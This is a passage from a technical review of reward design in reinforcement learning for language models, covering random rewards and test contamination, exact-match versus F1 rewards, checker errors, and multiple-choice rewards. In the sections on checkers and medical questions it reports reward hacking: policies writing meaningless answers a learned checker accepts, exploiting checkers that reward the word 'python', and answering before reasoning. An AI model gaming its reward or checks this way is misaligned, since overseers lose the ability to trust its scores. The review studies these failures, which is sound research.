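Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data contained the test problems (contamination). If so, random rewards might help the model recall answers instead of working them out. To test for contamination, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

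| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier American competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Given the same fragments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems, though many could not be solved from the text provided. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2.0% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH500, and it is consistent with the small gains on the 2025 AIME.

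Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each a random expression with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. Exact matches with the long decimal answers would have been too rare to learn from, so the correct reward gave partial credit according to how close the answer was. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best reward it had achieved in 16 attempts before training. Random and wrong-label rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones. When they reversed the reward, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones 1, performance collapsed. Wrong rewards therefore don't help in general, and the wrong-label reward in *Spurious Rewards* was given only for a particular, plausible wrong answer.

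Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. A model already gives a high probability to the tokens of a memorised answer, and Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping favours those tokens. In the 10-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so clipping kept that probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

But recall of stored answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differed from MATH500 in testing long decimal calculations, for which the model may have had no useful habit to amplify.

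*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the contamination argument to Qwen3-8B. That model gained substantially from incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. The paper treats the gain as initial evidence of contamination, but this is nearly circular, because contamination is supposed to explain the gain. In the more direct test with incomplete problems, training changed Qwen3-8B's recall less than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's.

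### Do random rewards do less harm to stronger models?

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on how often the model is right. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ right answers, a correct reward would give the right answers a combined reward above the group mean of $n(G-n)/G$. A random reward loses some of this by rewarding wrong answers and missing right ones. They call the loss $\Delta$ and show that

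$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

With 16 rollouts, the expected loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. A strong model therefore has a smaller expected loss, and its training should be steadier. But the loss is the same for 2 right answers as for 14, so the formula alone doesn't show an advantage for strong models over weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that when most answers are right, rewards for wrong answers make up a smaller share of the loss.

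The formula also doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a strong model, though it could explain why they do little damage. The expected loss equals the entire signal that a correct reward would have provided, so on average a random reward gives right answers no advantage, however strong the model is.

The experiments partly support the idea. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on responses from R1, improved with random rewards, whereas ordinary Llama models had got worse with them in *Spurious Rewards*. Without clipping, the distilled model's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score fell sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make comparable gains. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, the distilled Llama and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B improved, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy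 fluctuated.

Random rewards can therefore help models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Contamination could still contribute, since Chen and colleagues note that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show signs of it on MATH500. But the weak result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggests that contamination alone is not enough for random rewards to help.

### Identical rollouts, different results

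*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of rollout quality. The experiment used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and a later one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a selected, higher-quality mixture. Each checkpoint produced a fixed set of rollouts, and the researchers assigned rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The test was 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems.

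| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Highest final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts. This weakens the model-strength explanation, at least as Chen and colleagues formulate it. Both checkpoints trained on the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain why the later one gained more. Rollout quality may still matter, because both checkpoints gained more on average from the later checkpoint's rollouts. A looser version of the model-strength explanation could also still be right, since the later checkpoint was more accurate.

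With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, almost all of the later checkpoint's mean gain of 4.5 points came from the run that reached 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The comparison using the later checkpoint's rollouts doesn't depend on a single run.

The gains on new problems also show that a model's score can rise without memorised test answers. However, the later checkpoint may have been familiar with the method, because its extra training data included similar arithmetic problems.

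Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, random rewards raised a still later checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned from solving or recalling the training questions, because there were none. The instruction probably prompted the model to write in the style of a worked solution, and some runs happened to reinforce that style.

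*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 general chat prompts, it improved little on MATH and did worse on AMC.

Mao and colleagues also explain how random rewards can change behaviour without clipping. Swapping the 0s and 1s in a group reverses every advantage, so the unclipped updates average zero. Each individual update still moves the parameters. For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, such as the probability of writing code, the average change after a small step of size $\eta$ is approximately

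$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\; C\big),$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ describes the curvature of $f$, $C$ is the covariance of the updates, and $\mathrm{tr}$ sums the diagonal entries of their product. Steps in opposite directions cancel out in the parameters but not necessarily in behaviour, just as a step to either side from the bottom of a valley leads uphill. The change can be for better or worse. This fits the wide variation between runs, but it doesn't predict which models will improve.

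No single explanation accounts for all these results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The best-supported conclusion is that random rewards can bring out a method or style the model has already learned, or an answer it has memorized, but how the updates do this remains uncertain.

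### Controls for comparing rewards

An experiment that compares rewards should include a run with random rewards, using the same model, training prompts, number of steps and extractor. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a diagnostic. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points, but this was only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and the smaller figure is a fairer estimate of the value of correct answers. The experiment should also report the untrained model's score, because random rewards made some Llama models worse, and almost any reward would seem effective if compared only with those runs.

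One run is not enough to show how random rewards affect a model's score. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on its own fresh rollouts, four of eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the mean gain over all eight was 26.8 points. Researchers should report every run or the average, because selecting the best run by its test score uses the correct answers even if the training did not.

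The comparison also needs a second model family. *Spurious Rewards* tested two published methods, rewarding agreement with the majority answer and training on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families. The second model should preferably not have been through reinforcement learning already, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had, barely improved even with correct rewards.

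Finally, some of the test problems should be newer than the model. *Checking the Checkers* warns that an older benchmark can make any reward look useful. The 2025 AIME is new enough for Qwen2.5 but not for many later models. It also has only 30 questions, so *Spurious Rewards* cautions against reading much into differences of less than about 2 points. Generated problems allow larger tests but usually cover a narrower range of skills. If researchers must use an older benchmark, they can first give the model partial problems, as Wu and colleagues did, and see how many it completes from memory.

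## How exactly should an answer have to match the reference?

A short free-text answer can be partly right, so how closely it must match the reference affects what the policy learns.

### Exact match and partial credit

Once the extractor has found the answer, the program normalises it to remove differences that shouldn't matter. The usual rules, from the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, convert the text to lower case and delete punctuation, articles and extra spaces. The program then compares the result with the reference answer, or with each answer on a list of acceptable ones.

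Exact match gives 1 if the two texts are identical after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the policy's answer has $P$ words, the reference has $R$, and they share $S$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{P},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{S}{R},\qquad F_1=\frac{2S}{P+R},$$

where F1 is again the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here counted over words instead of responses. A more lenient version of exact match, cover exact match, gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.

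*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The reference answer is "20 June 1837".

| Answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | Token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June 1837 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| William IV died on 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 June 1838 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
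| 29 January 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a group of five rollouts contains the last four answers and one response with no answer. Under exact match, all five score 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Under F1, the advantages are 1.13 for "June 1837", 0.54 for the full sentence, 0.74 for the wrong year, and −1.20 for each of the other two. F1 gives a training signal here, but it reinforces the wrong year more strongly than the correct date in a full sentence.

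### Three rewards for a small search agent

In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for a very small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. They used GRPO to train it to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. Each time the model wrote a search query, the software inserted five passages, and the model continued until it answered or reached a limit of 10 turns or 8,192 tokens. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four linked facts.

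The researchers compared three rewards:

- **Exact match only.**
- **F1 only.**
- **F1 with a floor.** An answer that shares no words with the reference earns 0.1 if the response is well formed. The floor replaces an F1 of zero and adds nothing to higher scores.

They trained with each reward on three random seeds and kept everything else the same. They then tested the models on seven question-answering benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. Six of the benchmarks played no part in training. Because the runs differed in length, the main comparison uses each run's best checkpoint up to step 180, which all nine runs reached. The table gives the average exact-match score for these checkpoints.

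| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 only | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 0.092 |

Every run roughly tripled the untrained model's score, so even the exact-match reward helped. But that reward produced the lowest score at every seed, even though exact match was the evaluation metric. It also produced the lowest average score under token-F1 and cover exact match.

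If the three rewards were equally good, a reward named in advance would come last at all three seeds with probability $(1/3)^3$, or about 0.037. The researchers had singled out exact match before seeing the test results but had not registered a prediction that it would lose, so they also give a more cautious figure of 0.111, the probability that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last at all three seeds. The two F1 rewards were too close to rank.

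### Why did exact match come last?

The proposed explanation is that exact match too rarely gave different rewards to answers in the same group. At the start of training, only about 4.5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every question had that success rate, 79% of groups of five would contain no match and provide no training signal. The real share was probably higher, because some questions were harder than others. F1 can rank some of these wrong answers by how much they overlap with the reference.

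The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because Jayadas and colleagues did not record how rewards varied within groups. Exact match did produce the smallest updates at every seed, as expected under this mechanism. At two of the three seeds, the exact-match policy's uncertainty over tokens was also about the same after training as before, whereas it fell for most of the F1 policies. No run became unstable, so a weak signal is more plausible than a training failure.

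The models' behaviour differed most clearly in how often they finished their responses. At the start of training, between 62% and 68% of rollouts reached the token limit, nearly always without a usable answer. Both F1 rewards reduced that share to about 1% by the end. With exact match, the share was still 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% for the three seeds. On the four test benchmarks that require several linked facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 22.8% of their responses, compared with 12.7% for F1 only and 5.0% for F1 with a floor.

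When the exact-match models did finish, they answered about as well as the others. Among completed responses that used two searches, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for F1 only and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models may have finished different sets of questions.

Much of F1's benefit may therefore have come from teaching the policy to finish. Under exact match, a completed wrong answer and a response that runs out of tokens both score zero. F1 gives some reward to some completed wrong answers, and the floor rewards all the well-formed ones. The study didn't include a run combining exact match with a floor, which could have separated the value of finishing from the value of partial credit.

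Rewarding wrong answers also makes the training reward misleading. At seed 44, the run with the floored reward had the highest peak reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak exact-match rate during training, 20.5%. The F1-only run peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%.

The evidence against exact match is weaker than the consistent ranking suggests. Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report its score, which inflates the results and may do so unevenly. The F1-only reward beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and the researchers consider only the last gap clearly larger than this selection effect. That gap comes from seed 44, where the exact-match score later rose from 0.249 at step 180 to 0.318 at step 310, so exact match may simply start slowly. The later score is above the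 floored reward's 0.309 but below the F1-only reward's 0.352.

The study also covers only one model and one training dataset. Larger groups might solve the problem without partial credit. At the same 4.5% success rate, using 16 rollouts per group instead of 5 would reduce the share of groups with no match from 79% to 48%.

### Conflicting results from larger models

Song and colleagues had already compared these rewards on Qwen2.5-7B and also favoured F1. Across three benchmarks, the average exact-match score was 53.0% after training with F1 and 36.3% after training with exact match. The difference was 3 points on HotpotQA and more than 20 on each of the other two. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for free-text answers. Cover exact match did almost as well as F1, but it often led the model to write long answers with irrelevant information around the right one.

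The runs in this comparison differed in more than the matching rule. Exact match scored +1 or −1, while F1 ranged from 0 to 1. Both runs included a penalty of 2 for a badly formed response, so the penalty was larger relative to the accuracy reward in the F1 run. Each result also comes from a single run.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training with F1 gave lower scores than training with exact match, even when they measured performance by F1. The F1 models increasingly stopped giving answers, and their overall score fell sharply as they did, while their accuracy on the questions they answered stayed fairly stable.

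Xu and colleagues attribute this to a missing answer earning the same zero as a wrong one, which lets the policy avoid answering. That explains how a policy could stop answering, but not why this happened with F1 and not with exact match. Exact match also gives zero for a missing answer, and it gives zero to more wrong answers than F1 does.

To remedy this, they subtracted 0.1 if the policy did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. With these penalties, F1 overtook exact match at both sizes. But they did not add the penalties to exact match, so the improvement may come from the penalties rather than from partial credit.

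The table compares exact-match scores across the studies. The last column covers F1 rewards that also favoured giving a well-formed answer, through either a floor or a penalty.

| Study | Model | Algorithm | Exact match | F1 alone | F1 with an incentive to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | Qwen3.5-0.8B | GRPO | 0.271 | 0.305 | 0.307 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.321 |
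| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.429 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforce++ | 0.363 (with the same penalty) | – | 0.530 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different training data, search systems and benchmarks. (Reinforce++, like GRPO, is an algorithm that doesn't use a value model.) F1 with an incentive to answer scored higher than exact match in every row, while F1 alone scored higher at 0.8 billion parameters and lower at 3 and 7 billion. Model size may not be the reason. Jayadas and colleagues point out that their F1-only policy kept answering even though it had no protection against the same collapse, and they don't establish what triggers the collapse.

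### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Exact match gives no reward for a correct date written inside a sentence, while F1 gives two thirds of the full reward for a date with the wrong year. Any checker, meaning the whole procedure for deciding whether an answer is right, can either deny reward to a correct answer, called a false rejection (or false negative), or reward a wrong one, called a false acceptance (or false positive). The strict and lenient number extractors tested on GSM8K showed the same trade-off.

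When rule-based checkers for mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the standard. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 78% to 95% of correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. One rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

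Small details of a checker's setup can greatly change which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

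In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Because this is a share of the rejected answers only, the checker may still have recognised most correct answers. The most common causes of these errors were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

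In GRPO, false rejections can leave a group of rollouts with no training signal. Early in one of the *TinyV* training runs, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, but the figure was only 35% when language models judged the same answers. For the other 15% of questions, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but received no reward.

False rejections can also train the policy toward one notation. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct but the checker accepts only two of those four. The accepted answers receive an advantage of 1.73, while the two rejected correct answers receive −0.58, the same as the wrong ones.

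### Adding a language model as a second checker

Xu, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to review the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Using it during training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% and added about 6% to the training time. Almost all of the gain came from a benchmark they built from problems with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points.

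Huang and colleagues used a similar arrangement, with a 1.5-billion-parameter general reasoning model as the second checker. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. When trained on the general science questions with a different second checker, it scored 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 41.4% with rules alone.

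A more accurate checker is not always a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which improved its judgements on a fixed set of answers. But when they trained a policy with it, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell, because the policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the checker accepted. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, lower than with the original checker.

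Language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong answers more often than rules do. In one comparison on MATH-500, cited in *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But a reward model for mathematics, tested on a different set of answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, though it rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

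### Which errors do more harm?

If errors occur at random, their effect depends largely on one number. Let $f_-$ be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and $f_+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-f_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $f_+$, so the difference is

$$J=1-f_--f_+ .$$

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only this difference can guide learning on average. In the MATH-500 comparison, $J$ is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. At $J=0$, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when $J$ is negative, the reward favours wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its average direction.

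Training can survive many random errors. *Checking the Checkers* reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives $J=0.2$, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. It did not learn with half the rewards reversed, so the signal left at 40% mattered. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant, and its performance collapsed with 30% reversed.

Even at the same $J$, false acceptances seem to do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In a code-generation experiment with $J=0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

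The difference becomes much larger when errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied this on a relatively simple task by building specific mistakes into the checker. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the pattern and how much extra reward the pattern brought. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ reliably predicted them.

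A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese. But it still had to answer correctly to earn the reward, whereas the word "python" earned the reward by itself. This is the main reason to worry more about false acceptances. But false acceptances need not be harmful. In another study covered by the synthesis, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

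Researchers disagree about whether to choose a checker with few false acceptances or one with the highest $J$. The experiments with built-in mistakes support avoiding false acceptances when the policy could learn to trigger them, while $J$ is a better guide when errors are close to random. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules recognise nearly all correct answers, and rules backed by a language model elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because a checker that was reliable on early answers may fail on later ones.

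## Are multiple-choice questions a sound source of reward?

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of matching free-text answers that differ in wording or notation. A correct diagnosis, for example, can be worded in many ways. The format also makes almost any subject checkable, and medicine and law have large collections of exam questions with answer keys.

The drawback is that a letter is little evidence of how the policy chose it. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A policy can also rule out distractors (wrong options) that look implausible, without understanding the option that remains. A correct answer reached in either way earns the same accuracy reward as one reached by sound reasoning.

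### Gains and shortcuts on medical questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 19,178 medical exam questions. A response earned 1 if it ended with the right letter in a box and 0 otherwise. The resulting model, AlphaMed, improved on all six of their medical benchmarks, two of which come from the same exams as the training questions.

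| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 75.2% | 80.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7% | 58.4% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 13.0% | 22.1% |

These are large gains for such a simple reward, but it is unclear how much came from better formatting, because no run rewarded the model only for boxing its answer. All six benchmarks also have fixed answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaMed's performance on open-ended clinical questions is unknown.

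The model learned more from some question sets than from others. In smaller runs, doubling the training set from 1,200 to 2,400 questions raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 59.9% with MedQA questions and from 57.4% to 58.8% with MedMCQA questions. With PubMedQA questions, it stayed at about 55.6%. The reward on PubMedQA questions levelled off after about 20 steps, and progressively fewer groups contained both right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noisy, uninformative questions. A program had generated the questions from research abstracts and used negation words to decide whether the answer was yes or no. The model may have learned to look for the same words, but this is untested.

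In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-3B learned shortcuts when they trained it on MedQA with PPO. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formed response. The model first learned the format and began to reason more concisely. Its reasoning then became much shorter, and it started to give its answer first, for example with "The correct answer is C", and justify it afterwards. Later it wrote its reasoning before the opening tag, and finally moved it back inside, though it still used shortcuts on some questions.

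When the researchers penalised early answers, the model worded them differently instead. Penalising wrong answers made the behaviour more common and slightly lowered accuracy. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that listing the options makes it easy for a model to name the right answer without working it out. A model that does so isn't always guessing, since it may have already learned the answer, but the reward then does little to improve its reasoning.

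Even so, the model matched a supervised fine-tuned model on MedQA and beat it by about 8 points on health questions from MMLU-Pro. This comparison doesn't show how much the model improved on the untrained model, and the supervised model was at a disadvantage because it had learned to answer without reasoning.

### How often does flawed reasoning earn the reward?

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that a response with flawed reasoning still picks the right option:

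$$\Pr(\text{right option}\mid\text{flawed reasoning})=(1-\lambda)\,s+\frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the time the policy guesses at random. Otherwise, it follows a systematic preference, which leads it to the right option with probability $s$. Weak distractors raise $s$ because the policy can eliminate them even with poor reasoning, while strong distractors lower it because they match the mistakes the policy tends to make.

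The table gives some illustrative values with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Options ($n$) | Preference for the right option ($s$) | Chance of an undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Going from four options to ten removes less than a quarter of the undeserved rewards, because it affects only the guessing term. Two options with a strong distractor do slightly better than four with weak distractors. In practice, $n$ and $s$ are not independent, since a longer list is more likely to include a strong distractor.

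Guessing and elimination also affect training differently. If a policy guesses among four options on a question it can't solve, at least one of eight rollouts will be right 90% of the time. The lucky rollouts get a positive advantage, up to 2.65 if there is only one. With a free-text answer, all eight would probably be wrong and the group would give no signal. Rewarding lucky guesses adds noise, but they aren't tied to any particular line of reasoning, so the errors tend to cancel out over many questions. Elimination, however, is a method the policy can learn and repeat, which makes it more like the systematic checker errors that did the most damage in earlier experiments.

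Some evidence suggests that models do more than guess. Liu and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model five attempts at each MedQA training question, and it failed all five on 43% of them. Random guessing among four options would fail all five only 24% of the time, so the model must often have favoured a particular wrong option or failed to give a readable answer.

Guo and colleagues also directly measured undeserved rewards, which go to responses with a right answer but flawed reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answer and reasoning in each response, and people checked its judgements. Increasing the number of options from two to ten reduced the share of responses with a right answer but flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a different dataset, making the distractors stronger reduced this share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

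### Does the number of options matter?

To test the effect of the number of options separately, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct separately on each of the five versions, including the original, using GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a baseline that leaves out the rollout being scored. They chose Qwen2 over Qwen2.5 because of concerns about contamination. They tested every trained model on all five versions of 1,413 held-out questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the highest score for each model and test in bold.

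| Model | Options in training | 2-option test | 4-option test | 6-option test | 8-option test | 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | **80.3** | 67.8 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 80.0 | **70.0** | 63.8 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 79.6 | 69.6 | **64.1** | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 63.9 | **60.9** | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 | **58.6** |
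| Qwen2-7B | 2 | **77.6** | 64.2 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4 | 72.2 | **65.2** | **58.2** | 51.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6 | 71.2 | 64.4 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 56.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 | **53.5** | **50.1** |

The Llama model always did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. Qwen2 did so in three of the five tests. Training with two options instead of ten lowered accuracy on the ten-option test by 6.2 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen2. Training with ten options instead of two lowered accuracy on the two-option test by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen2.

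Small mismatches mattered much less. On the four-option test, Llama's scores after training with four, six, eight or ten options were all within 0.4 points of each other, a difference of about five questions. With 1,413 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so many of the best scores in the table may be due to chance. Guo and colleagues conclude that training with too many options is generally safer than training with too few, but that the advantage depends on the model. Qwen2's large loss on the two-option test is a clear exception.

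If the training questions have too few options, a model can add more. Guo and colleagues had each policy model expand two-option questions to ten options before training. On the ten-option test, Llama's score rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still below the 58.6% it reached with the original options. Qwen2's score rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, about the same as with the original options. Wrong options written by a 120-billion-parameter model worked no better, which suggests that most of the benefit came from matching the test format.

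### Weak and strong distractors

The same researchers then kept the number of options at two and varied the distractor. They measured each distractor's strength by having a model answer the question eight times and counting how often it chose that distractor. The table gives accuracy on the ten-option test, with strength measured from each policy model's own answers.

| Distractors kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
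|---|---|---|
| Weakest one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Compared with random distractors, weak ones clearly lowered accuracy, by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen2. Strong ones raised it by only 0.8 and 0.3 points respectively, which chance could explain. Using Llama's mistakes to choose distractors for Qwen2 produced almost the same score as using Qwen2's own, although Guo and colleagues report that a model's own mistakes are the best guide to distractor strength.

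Weak distractors could do harm in two ways. They may reward flawed reasoning, as the formula implies, or they may make questions so easy that the policy answers them correctly in every rollout, which gives no training signal. With the weakest distractors, the share of such questions rose quickly, and the policy's responses became shorter. The lost training signal may therefore account for part of the damage.

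To strengthen distractors, Guo and colleagues developed a procedure called iterative distractor curation:

1. The policy model answers the question several times, and the software records which wrong options attract it.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by default, writes a new distractor.
3. A language model checks that the new distractor doesn't mean the same as the correct answer.
4. If too few distractors attract the policy, the software adds the new one, provided it attracts some wrong answers. Otherwise the new one replaces the weakest distractor, provided it is stronger.
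5. After seven rounds, the software keeps the option set with the most effective distractors and the lowest success rate for the policy.

The third step matters because a generated "distractor" can be correct. In 35,000 attempts, the generator produced 652 options equivalent to the right answer, affecting 4.4% of questions. One example was "Vitamin B1" when the correct answer was thiamine. Without this check, training could penalise a policy for a correct answer. The whole procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

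Training on the original MedQA questions raised Qwen2-7B's average accuracy on five medical benchmarks from 39.39% to 40.89%, and training on the questions with the new distractors raised it to 42.62%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 48.63% to 49.45% with the original questions and to 51.90% with the new distractors. The new distractors therefore account for 1.73 and 2.45 points of total gains of just over 3 points. Guo and colleagues report that the gains were stable across repeated runs and that the method also worked on legal questions.

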